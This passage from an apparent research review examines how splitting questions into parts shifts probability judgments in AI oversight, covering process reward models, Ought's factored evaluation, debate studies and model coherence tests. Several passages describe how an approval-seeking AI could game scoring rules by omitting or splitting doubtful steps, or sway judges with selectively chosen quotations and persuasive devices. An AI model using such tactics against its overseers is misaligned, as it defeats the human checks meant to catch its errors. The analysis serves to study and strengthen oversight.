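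The two rules can also rank arguments differently. An argument with five independent steps at 92% passes the threshold at every step, and the product is 66%. If four steps are at 99% and one is at 88%, the argument fails because of that one step, even though the product is higher, at 85%.

Which rule comes closer to the truth depends on whether the steps tend to fail together. If the individual estimates are correct, the probability that all the steps hold can't be higher than the lowest estimate or lower than 100% minus the sum of the doubts. For five steps at 90%, that means between 50% and 90%. The product, 59%, is correct if the steps are independent, and the weakest-link figure, 90%, is correct if they all fail in the same circumstances.

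The rules also respond differently to biased estimates. If each of five estimates falls from 97% to 90%, their product falls from 86% to 59%. Under the weakest-link rule, the effect of the same drop depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 85%, the verdict doesn't change, but with a threshold of 95%, every step fails. Only a few errors change the decision under this rule.

Process reward models score each step of a solution, often to help choose the best of several solutions, and both ways of combining scores are used with them. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores for some of these models and takes the lowest score, without a threshold, for others. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), either rule is generally acceptable if each score is the probability that a step is correct. Some models instead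 estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and for these the last score works better. If such a model gives 80% after each of five steps, its estimate for the solution is 80%, but multiplying the scores would count the same doubt five times and give 33%.

Multiplication also favours short solutions, because each extra step can only lower the product. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested what happens when a solution leaves out a necessary step. The test used seven scoring models and two sets of mathematics problems, with 32 solutions to each problem. In all 14 combinations of model and problem set, deleting a step from one solution changed the choice of solution more often under the product rule than under the geometric mean, which corrects for length. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points, and the difference from the lowest-score rule was 10.1 points.

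Choosing a different solution doesn't always make the result worse, because a solution with a missing step can still have the right answer. On unedited solutions, one of the scoring models picked a correct answer to 447 of 500 easier problems with either the product or the geometric mean. On 500 harder problems, it picked 372 correct answers with the product and 369 with the geometric mean. The product rule's weakness therefore matters more when the overseer wants a complete argument than when only the final answer counts.

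An AI system seeking approval can exploit this by leaving out doubtful steps. Under the weakest-link rule, it would do better to split them. A step with a probability of 88% fails a 90% threshold, but if it is split into two steps of about 94% each, both pass. Splitting leaves the product at 88% if the judge is coherent. If the judge prefers middling figures and gives each half 90%, the product drops to 81%, so under the product rule, adding steps helps the reviewing system, which is trying to block the release.

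## Human judges who see one piece at a time

People clearly have these tendencies, since most of the evidence for them comes from people, including physicians and search planners. It is less clear how strongly the tendencies affect human judges in AI oversight. These judges read evidence, often alongside arguments from AI systems rewarded for a particular verdict, and some see only one piece of the case. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call the cognitive and social properties of these judgments "strikingly under-examined".

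### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In 2020 Ought published an early direct trial of factored evaluation. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it whose probability of being true was either 90% or higher, or 10% or lower. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

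Some judges saw only the claim, while others saw it with quotations for and against. In the longest version, subclaims linked the quotations to the claim. These arguments had 4.2 steps on average. Judges saw each step without the others and estimated either how likely a subclaim was given its quotations, or how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

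At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their answers by taking a percentile. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 1st is close to the lowest answer. An argument passed only if every step's combined figure was above a threshold (a weakest-link rule). Ought mainly wanted high precision (the share of accepted claims that are true). For each version, it chose the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision above 80%.

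| What judges saw | Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 72nd, 59% | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 30th, 69% | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 1st, 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time, so 55% is hardly better than chance. In a separate test, judges who guessed without evidence whether claims were true were right about only 20 of 51. Quotations helped, but it is unclear whether subclaims helped further. In the counts behind the table, judges gave 33 correct verdicts out of 51 without subclaims and 34 out of 49 with them, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two versions differ. Some judges in the longest version were also given more text.

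Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data and tested them on the same arguments, which makes the accuracy figures look better than they would on new arguments. For the longest version, the 1st percentile with a threshold of 29% gave 67% accuracy and 90% precision. Accuracy fell to 59% with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and to 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%. Precision fell to 60% in both cases.

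The results were this sensitive because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Each argument in the longest version received about 32 judgments, and under the best setting one very low judgment could be enough to reject the claim. An overseer who kept that setting but hired twice as many judges would probably reject more true claims, because more judgments make a very low one more likely.

### Why false claims looked likely

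One of Ought's findings looks like the inflation that support theory predicts. Judges who saw only the claim gave a median probability of 50%, whether it was true or false. When judges saw steps from the longest version, the average probability was above 50% for most steps, even where the expert had written the claim to be false. They still gave true claims higher probabilities than false ones, so the evidence was of some use in telling them apart.

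However, these judges saw evidence as well as a list of subclaims, and the person who wrote the claim had chosen the supporting quotations. People tend to find a claim more likely after reading several sentences picked to support it, with or without a list of subclaims. The instructions may also have raised some of the probabilities, since a judge told to assume that all the subclaims are true can reasonably rate the main claim as likely even if it and the subclaims are false.

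Subclaims also differ from the branches in most unpacking experiments because they are reasons that jointly support one conclusion. The branches are separate ways for something to happen, as heart disease and cancer are separate ways to die of natural causes. To find out whether the split itself raised estimates, Ought would have needed another group of judges who read the same subclaims and quotations together and gave one probability for the whole argument.

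Ought's own analysis of the errors points to missing context. It counted nine false claims that had passed when using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. In eight of them, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. The film reviewer meant immature adults, and other parts of the film review make this fairly clear, for example by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate.

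A quotation like this can make a false claim seem more than 60% likely to a judge who sees nothing else, while someone who has read the whole review would put it below 10%. The judge who answers 60% may be using the evidence provided well. The split has removed the information that would correct the answer, and rewording the question cannot restore it. An AI system that chooses its own quotations would have a reason to look for such misleading ones.

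The second expert was supposed to supply the missing context but could only use short quotations, and no short passage showed that the activists were adults. Other flaws could not be shown by quotation. One argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China, when the reviewer was excited that people could see the film's artistic treatment of history. The flaw was that nothing in the review supported the claim about politics, so the second expert had no sentence to quote against it. Ought suggested letting the second expert write claims as well, such as "These could be adults."

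Judges also rejected 12 true claims. Experts' mistakes in writing the claim or building the argument contributed substantially to eight of these rejections. In other cases, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a few quotations, as when a reviewer spends two paragraphs describing what makes a film avant-garde without using the word. Splitting an argument can therefore make a claim look either less or more likely, depending on what the pieces leave out.

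### Judges who know the AI's answer

Ought's judges began with no strong opinion about the claims. But in practice, a judge often knows which answer an AI system gave and expects it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how this expectation affects oversight. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes.

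They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman's group suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. In 399 attempts at factual exam questions, however, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly.

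People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will fail as models improve. The comparison doesn't prove that questioning was useless, because people probably ask more when a question is harder. A set of reading-comprehension questions showed no such pattern.

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and an artificial language called Lojban. All participants could question a model that answered about 75% of the questions correctly, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. People who hadn't read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who had read them were right 73% of the time, which was not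 significantly different from the model.

A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), also reports the probabilities that people gave. The average shift towards the model's answer was equivalent to moving from 50% to 83% without the two arguments, and from 50% to 74% with them. People who read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, although this comparison was exploratory. Their probabilities were less accurate overall, with an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other group, possibly because they also trusted the model less when it was right, which was most of the time.

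The main experiment, which gave judges more time and better tools, involved 106 freelancers who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They gave a probability, saw an answer from GPT-4 (an older OpenAI model), gave a second probability, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. About half also received six research questions that the model wrote to help them check its answer. Those who received the research questions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

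In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Their written explanations suggest that many people counted finding no contradictory information as support for the answer. For the 12 problems the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The six questions divided the work of checking into parts. People who received them moved about as far towards the model's answer as the other group when the model was wrong, and less far when it was right. This is evidence that listing parts doesn't always raise confidence in an answer, but it is weak because the questions listed things to check rather than ways the answer could be true.

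What judges see alongside each piece also affects their judgments. In the ten experiments on AI assistance in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked single sentences written by an AI system. They relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its own verdict and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and selected evidence. Xu and colleagues also showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI suggestions were correct and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where the AI was wrong.

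A list of parts may therefore do less harm than the AI system's verdict shown beside it. An overseer who shows both would also struggle to tell which one changed the judge's estimate.

### Human judges in debates

Debate also gives the judge an opponent's case. Beth Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to locate. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help human judges answer questions about a text they could not read in full. But Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that when debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, debate produced better verdicts than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

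Debate also helped human judges more than consultancy did in newer studies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, described earlier, debate improved human accuracy by about 16 percentage points, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate was slightly larger, from 43.1% to 62.5%, when the researchers combined several people's answers by majority vote.

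Voting reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it wouldn't remove a tendency that most judges share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes such systematic error as a weakness of debate identified in research plans at both the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Anthropic, an AI company. None of these human studies compared a judge's probability for a whole claim with separate probabilities for its parts, so they don't show whether unpacking causes such errors.

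### When each side lists what helps it

In a debate, each side has a reason to unpack only the possibilities that help it, as with the writing and reviewing systems in the payment example. The judge then sees two lists of possibilities, each chosen to influence the verdict.

Lawyers already use the unpacking effect. JD Supra's *Account for the Unpacking Effect*, a trade advice article, recommends that plaintiffs break a damages claim into categories and that defendants present it as a single figure. According to the article, though, researchers haven't studied the practice much.

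The evidence about how lawyers judge their own cases is better. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) reports six studies in which lawyers gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail. Lawyers were also more likely to reject a settlement offer when the ways to win were listed, and to accept it when the ways to lose were listed. They were judging the kind of question they deal with at work, so expertise probably wouldn't protect judges in a debate from this effect.

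An obvious reply is that the opponent can unpack the other side, which support theory predicts will lower the estimate again. In the earlier example, where the direct estimate was 10%, the reviewer's list raised the support for an outage from 1 to 1.5, and the writer's list raised the support for no outage from 9 to 12. If the judge sees both lists, the estimate is

1.5 / (1.5 + 12) = 11%.

The two lists nearly cancel out, whereas the reviewer's list alone would have given an estimate of 14%. They would cancel exactly if they raised the two supports in the same proportion. That may be hard to achieve because software can fail in many distinct ways, while success often just means that none of them happens. If the reviewer found more causes and raised the support for an outage to 2, the estimate would return to 14%, even with the writer's list included.

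The reply works less well when an overseer collects separate estimates and adds them up. In the earlier example, each of the four causes had support of 0.5 against an alternative of 9.5, which gave a total of 20%. If the writer's list adds 3 to the alternative, the estimate for each cause falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 12.5), or 3.8%, and the total to about 15.4%. That is still well above the direct estimate of 10% and just above the 15% at which the company blocks a release. In factored evaluation, the judge may not see the opposing list unless the overseer attaches it to every step. Ought's rule that rebuttals must be quotations would also have kept an opponent from naming other possibilities.

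The closest experimental test of one-sided presentation is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive device: it repositioned information to anchor the judge, committed a logical fallacy, used technical jargon, or made a longer argument with an extra supporting reason. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. On average, the devices shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

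The longer argument is the device most similar to unpacking. It shifted verdicts by 11.1 points, but the confidence interval (−0.8 to 22.3) includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that it works by itself. The longer argument also added a new reason, whereas strict unpacking only redescribes something already in the question.

Liu and colleagues probably measured something close to a worst case. Before showing the debates to people, they tried them on six language models and kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. They also rewrote only that side's arguments, so the opponent never answered the extra reason, although the reply about unpacking depends on the opponent doing so. The experiment shows that hearing from both sides isn't enough to protect a judge, but it doesn't show how well an opponent could undo the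 effect by responding.

Judges who recognised the manipulation seem to have resisted it better. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because people are quicker to see bias in arguments they already reject. Speech order also mattered. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. An overseer who lets one debater present its list first may give it an additional advantage.

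### An experiment that would settle the matter

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only whether the wording of an oversight judgment is packed or unpacked. More broadly, the UK AI Security Institute writes in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* that it knows of no earlier human experiments on how small changes to the inputs affect scalable oversight methods.

A suitable experiment could use records of several hundred past software changes whose outcomes are known. All judges of a given change would receive the same file of code, test results and engineers' notes. One group would estimate the probability of an outage within 30 days. A second group would answer the same question, but the wording would list three possible causes and "any other cause". A third group would give a separate probability for each of these causes, and the researchers would add them up. The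 causes would have to be mutually exclusive, and the file would already have to mention each named cause, so that the list added no facts.

The choice of causes could still serve as a hint. To prevent this, the researchers would draw the named causes at random from those in the file and tell the judges so. In other groups, an AI system would choose the causes and be rewarded for raising the estimate in some groups and lowering it in others. Comparing these lists with the random ones would show how much an interested party gains from choosing the causes. Another group would see a list from each side, and the second debater could read the first list before writing its own. This would test whether an opponent can cancel the effect.

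Some comparisons would also need to show judges the same number of answer lines, since partition dependence could otherwise explain part of the result. The researchers could repeat the experiment with conditions that must all hold, asking some groups whether each condition holds and others whether it fails. That would show whether the wording reverses the error in a safety argument.

The known outcomes would show whether a list had distorted or corrected the estimates. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the researchers should also compare the squared error of each estimate and count how many releases the company would have wrongly blocked or allowed.

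The experiment would need about 600 judges in each group to detect an increase from 10% to 14%, if judges' estimates of the same risk have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. This assumes one estimate per judge and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Having each person judge several changes would reduce that number. The effect on summed probabilities should be easier to detect, as it was among Hill's search planners, so researchers with a small budget could start there.

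## Do models' direct and recomposed estimates agree?

A language model that gets each question in a separate conversation has no access to its earlier answers. Researchers can therefore collect a direct estimate and a recomposed one from the same judge without the problem that may have affected Hill's search planners, who had just told an interviewer their first figure. Questioning a model thousands of times is also cheap. The third premise of the argument for concern is that the judges used in oversight share people's tendency to give higher estimates once the parts are listed. Several research groups have tested whether models' probabilities are consistent with one another, but only some of their tests could have detected that tendency.

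### Older models and GPT-5

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, all of which newer models have replaced. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. For each pair they asked for the probabilities of the single events and of various combinations, then checked the answers against equations that hold for any coherent judge. One of these is

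P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

If A is rain and B is cold, "rain" and "cold without rain" are mutually exclusive branches that together cover "rain or cold". A result above zero means the estimates for the branches add up to more than the estimate for the whole, which is explicit subadditivity.

For all four models, the equations' totals deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. Equations that add as many probabilities as they subtract averaged close to zero. Those with one extra added term, like the one above, came out too high, and those with two came out about twice as far off. The larger models were more coherent, but none was perfectly coherent.

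This pattern doesn't require any neglect of unnamed parts. Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler, in which a judge draws a few samples from memory and blends them with a prior expectation centred on 50%. With N samples and a prior of strength β, the average estimate for an event whose underlying probability is θ is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

If N is 10 and β is 1, every estimate moves a sixth of the way towards 50%. Suppose the underlying probability of an outage is 10%, divided equally among four exclusive causes. The direct estimate is then about 17%, while the estimates for the four causes are about 10% each and total 42%. The pull towards equal shares follows the same arithmetic when each cause has its own yes-or-no question. This shift inflates the sum of separate answers, but it gives no reason to expect a single answer to rise when the question names the causes.

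*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found far fewer errors in GPT-5, a newer model. In an experiment shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, people gave 78 probabilities about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states, alone and in combination. For each of 553 participants, GPT-5 answered the same questions in the role of a person with the same age, gender, education and home state.

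| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of "A and B" that exceeded A or B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Judgments of "A or B" that fell below A or B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average gap from 100%, two opposite outcomes | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average gap from 100%, four exclusive outcomes | 125 points | 0.1 points |

The last row bears most directly on unpacking. Two states have four possible results, such as Biden winning both, and the probabilities of the four should total 100%. People missed this by 125 points on average. A total cannot fall short by more than 100 points, so many of their totals must have been far too high. GPT-5's totals were almost exactly right. (The human gap of 24.8 points for opposite outcomes counts misses in both directions, so it is compatible with the earlier finding that two-way totals average about 100%.)

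However, GPT-5 could see its seven most recent questions and answers, and the experiment grouped questions about the same pair of states. The model could therefore have made each answer consistent with earlier ones, which it couldn't have done if each question came in a separate conversation. It had presumably also learned who won the election, although the instructions told it to answer as if the result were unknown. But it rated Trump more likely than Biden to win Georgia, which Biden won, so it wasn't simply repeating the result.

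Nearly one in five of GPT-5's judgments about conjunctions still broke the rules of probability. Its error rates for conjunctions and disjunctions were almost equal and were strongly correlated across the simulated participants (0.97, compared with 0.03 for people). GPT-5 would show this pattern if it treated "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" as the exact opposite of "Trump wins both", because overestimating one would then mean underestimating the other. GPT-5 may therefore overestimate the chance that every subclaim in a chain is true, even though its probabilities for mutually exclusive branches sum correctly.

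### A direct answer and a weighted average

The research organisation LawZero is working on an AI predictor whose training penalises inconsistent probabilities. In *Latent Coherence*, Peter Potash tested how consistent seven models from 2026 are without such training. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so no model could adjust an answer to fit its earlier ones.

In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55%, and one source, a newspaper, reports that the plant will stay open. The model estimates the probability of closure, for which the correct answer is 30.7%. In other conversations it estimates the probability that the newspaper is careful (correctly 25.8%) or careless (74.2%), and the probability of closure in each case (11.4% and 37.4%). By the law of total probability,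 the recomposed estimate from correct answers is

0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4% = 30.7%.

Potash measured the gap between a model's two estimates in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a move from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The residual is the log-odds of the direct estimate minus the log-odds of the recomposed one. In the payment example, where the two estimates were 10% and 20%, it is

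ln(0.1/0.9) − ln(0.2/0.8) = −0.81.

The models' gaps were much smaller than this on average:

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Lean | Recomposed estimate closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | +0.08 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.11 | 49% |
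| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | +0.14 | 44% |

Ignoring direction, the average gap between direct and recomposed estimates was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The median gaps were 0.3 and 0.5 points, respectively.

A gap can arise because a model's answers change with the wording or because its judgments conflict. To separate these, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the residuals for one item are +0.4, −0.5 and +0.1 in the three wordings, they average zero, so the model's answers are unstable but don't consistently disagree. If the residuals are +0.3, +0.4 and +0.2, the conflict remains after rewording. The persistent gap in the table estimates the gap that remains after correcting for rewording noise. It is a root mean square,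 which gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the average gap. This happens for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was exact on most items and far off on a few.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between direct and recomposed estimates. Most of GLM's gap came from unstable answers, which an overseer could reduce by asking several times and averaging the answers, but much of Gemini's persisted. A persistent gap was statistically clear for Gemini, DeepSeek, Claude Haiku 5.5 and, at a much lower level, GPT-6.1 Sol.

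The lean is the signed average of the residuals, so a positive lean means that direct estimates tend to be higher than recomposed ones. If all models overestimated listed branches, the weights in the recomposed estimate would add up to more than 100% and every lean would be negative. Haiku and DeepSeek had positive leans. For most models, the lean accounted for little of the persistent gap because the errors varied in direction from item to item, so lowering every recomposed estimate by a fixed amount would fail as a correction. These results are evidence against uniform inflation across models.

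These results are weaker evidence against unpacking effects in general. A weighted average leaves little room for inflation, because the weights can inflate it only if they sum to more than 100%. Most items had only two branches, such as a careful and a careless source, and the models' typical total was within 2 points of 100%. People's two-way totals also average about 100%. Rescaling the weights to total exactly 100% removed at most about a quarter of any model's average gap, so the incoherence came mainly from elsewhere. The three-label totals in *Beyond Calibration* were much further from 100%.

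Potash also removed items in which the relevant probabilities were below 10% or above 90%. The causes of a software outage, at 5% each, would fall outside the tested range, even though a pull towards 50% raises small probabilities most.

The structure of the problem mattered more than whether the evidence was in numbers or words. All seven models were nearly coherent on items about sources or faults when the records stated every probability. Six also had average gaps of only 0.04 to 0.11 when an inspection log described three possible faults in words such as "usually". The gaps were largest, at 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, when the evidence was in words and the claim combined several subclaims that must all hold. The conjunction fallacy would make direct estimates for such claims too high. Haiku and DeepSeek may have made this error, since their direct estimates tended to be higher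 than their recomposed ones. Gemini's direct estimates on these items were lower than its recomposed ones by 0.32 on average, so models don't all share this error either.

If an overseer converts a model's verbal answers into numbers, the results could also be incoherent because of the vocabulary rather than because the question was split. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models interpret probability words much as people do, but that the numbers they give for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" don't add up to exactly 100%.

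Neither the direct nor the recomposed estimate was reliably more accurate. The recomposed estimate was closer to the truth for 39% to 49% of all items, depending on the model. When a model's two estimates differed by more than 0.5, the recomposed one was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, so a large gap can serve as a warning, but it can't be used to choose between the two estimates.

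In one item, splitting the question corrected a wrong direct answer. A table listed how many of 300 batteries kept their capacity, by production line and charging speed. Asked for the chance that a randomly chosen battery would keep its capacity if charged slowly, DeepSeek answered 67.35%. This is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly, but most of those came from the older line, whose slowly charged batteries kept their capacity more often. DeepSeek's separate answers for each line were all correct and combined to give the right figure, 60.5%.

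Longer reasoning didn't make models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 400 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used almost 17,000 and came third. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a single model. Wordings that led to more reasoning didn't lead to smaller gaps.

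### When the pieces ask a different question

A recomposed estimate can also go wrong because the judge and the overseer divide the subject differently. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested Jev, a commercial service, and Laya, a small model with about 421 million parameters. Both choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. The 2,500 test inputs came from three datasets in which every specific label belongs to one broad category.

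Each system chose directly among 150 specific labels for a customer's request in the CLINC150 dataset. In separate questions, it chose among ten broad categories and then, assuming each category in turn, among that category's 15 labels. Joy multiplied each category's probability by the probability of each label within it to get the recomposed estimates. The table gives the share of inputs for which the most probable label was correct.

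| Dataset | Jev, direct | Jev, recomposed | Laya, direct | Laya, recomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (factual questions) | 72.2% | 60.4% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| CLINC150 (customer requests) | 91.0% | 68.1% | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| MASSIVE (user requests) | 83.3% | 66.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

Recomposing made Jev less accurate and Laya more accurate on every dataset. The changes were largest on CLINC150, at −22.9 and +21.3 percentage points.

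Jev's errors came mostly from choosing the wrong category. When a customer wanted help paying an electricity bill, Jev's direct answer gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 100%. When asked for a broad category, Jev chose "utility", a natural choice for electricity. But the dataset files bill payments under "banking", which Jev gave 0%. The recomposed probability of "pay bill" was therefore also 0%, and "calculator" became the most probable label. On CLINC150, Jev chose the wrong category for 317 of 1,000 requests. For the other 683, it chose the wrong label within the category only 37 times.

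Splitting the question helped Laya, perhaps because Laya handled long lists of options badly. In one example, Laya had to identify the kind of answer needed for a question about the distance from a tennis net to the service line. When asked directly, it gave "sport" 94% and "distance" about 0.01%. When asked in two stages, it gave "distance" 95%. Shuffling the options changed Laya's direct choice in 62% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, but Jev's in only 6% to 20%. Laya's built-in adjustment of its probabilities also varies with the number of options. Splitting therefore changed the list length, the wording and the adjustment together, and Joy's results can't show which of them produced the gain.

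Recomposing can improve accuracy while worsening calibration. On MASSIVE, it raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points, but the average gap between Laya's confidence and its accuracy grew from 4.6 to 12.4 points. An overseer who accepts any answer above a fixed probability could therefore make worse decisions with the more accurate method.

The problem with the electricity bill can also arise in software review. An overseer might first ask whether a fault lies in the database or the network, and then how serious it would be. If the judge counts a lost database connection as a network fault but the overseer lists it under "database", the recomposed estimate can miss a danger that the direct estimate would have included.

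### Subgroups and subquestions

The parts of a question are sometimes easier for a model than the whole. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) repeatedly divided a population in two and prompted models to answer for each group. They then combined the answers, weighted by group size, into an estimate for the whole population. The models' direct estimates often differed from these combined estimates, violating the law of total probability.

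When the models answered as members of each group, the estimates built from small groups were often closer to human data than the direct ones. Wolf and colleagues call this the "macro fallacy". For example, a model asked what share of a country supports a new tax may have rough information about how young renters and retired homeowners feel, but fail to use it when the question mentions only the country. The effect persisted when the researchers divided the population differently, and a prompt that only hinted at the subgroups produced part of the improvement. This resembles the memory and attention explanations for unpacking in people, except that better use of information about the parts made estimates more accurate without necessarily making them higher.

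Subquestions can also help models predict events. The forecasting company FutureSearch had AI agents write questions about events in late 2025, such as whether US regulators would approve a particular eye drug by the end of the year. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an agent write three to five subquestions informative about the main question for 500 of these questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast each subquestion, and Gemini 3 Pro then received all of this material and forecast the main event.

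The researchers scored the forecasts by their average squared error (the Brier score). Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, but the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap widely. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4% of samples, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

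Bosse and colleagues describe the subquestions as a way of adding research effort, and that effort may explain the whole gain. GPT-5 searched the web for each subquestion, whereas the comparison forecasts relied on one round of research into the main question. The extra searches also ran two days later, when more news was available. To isolate the effect of the subquestions, researchers would need a third set of forecasts based on the same amount of extra research, done on the same dates, but without subquestions.

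With subquestions, the calibration error component of the Brier score fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The component that measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. Better evidence would usually improve that separation, so the additional forecasts may have helped by making the final ones less extreme or less biased. The differences are small, though, and could be chance.

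The improvement in calibration is also weak evidence that subquestions did not inflate the forecasts. On the full set of 1,499 questions, about 29% of the events happened, but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. If subquestions had raised these already high forecasts, calibration should have become worse.

### Dividing a rubric among calls

Rubric grading provides the strongest evidence that splitting work can improve a model's judgments. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, compared a judge that returned all its verdicts in one call with the same model judging some of the criteria in each of several calls. Every call included the complete work under review, which avoided the missing context that misled Ought's judges.

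The main test used an AI system's attempt, taken from PaperBench, to replicate a research paper. Experts had already graded the attempt on 116 criteria. Akinwande and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.79 when the criteria were divided among calls and 0.60 when one call covered them all. The single call still reached only 0.60 when it was given as much computation as all the separate calls combined.

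Their proposed explanation is that a judge has limited attention to divide among its verdicts. When there are too many, it examines some criteria properly and decides the rest from superficial cues, mostly by failing them. Dividing the rubric might then justifiably raise a grade, because the judge finds evidence that the work meets the criteria. An overseer who saw only the higher grade could mistake this correction for unpacking inflation.

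Smaller groups of criteria weren't always better. Groups of 32 reached a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one criterion per call, and used about one twenty-third as much input text. Seeing neighbouring criteria together may have helped the judge interpret each one, though the experiment didn't test this. Asking for a table with a supporting quotation for every criterion also helped a single call when there were few criteria, but with 116 criteria the judge did slightly worse with the table than with a plain request.

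Dividing the work could also make up for a weaker judge. On the same kind of material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75 with a divided rubric, while the stronger Opus 4.6 reached 0.68 in a single ordinary call. Opus 4.6 matched Sonnet when given extra computation.

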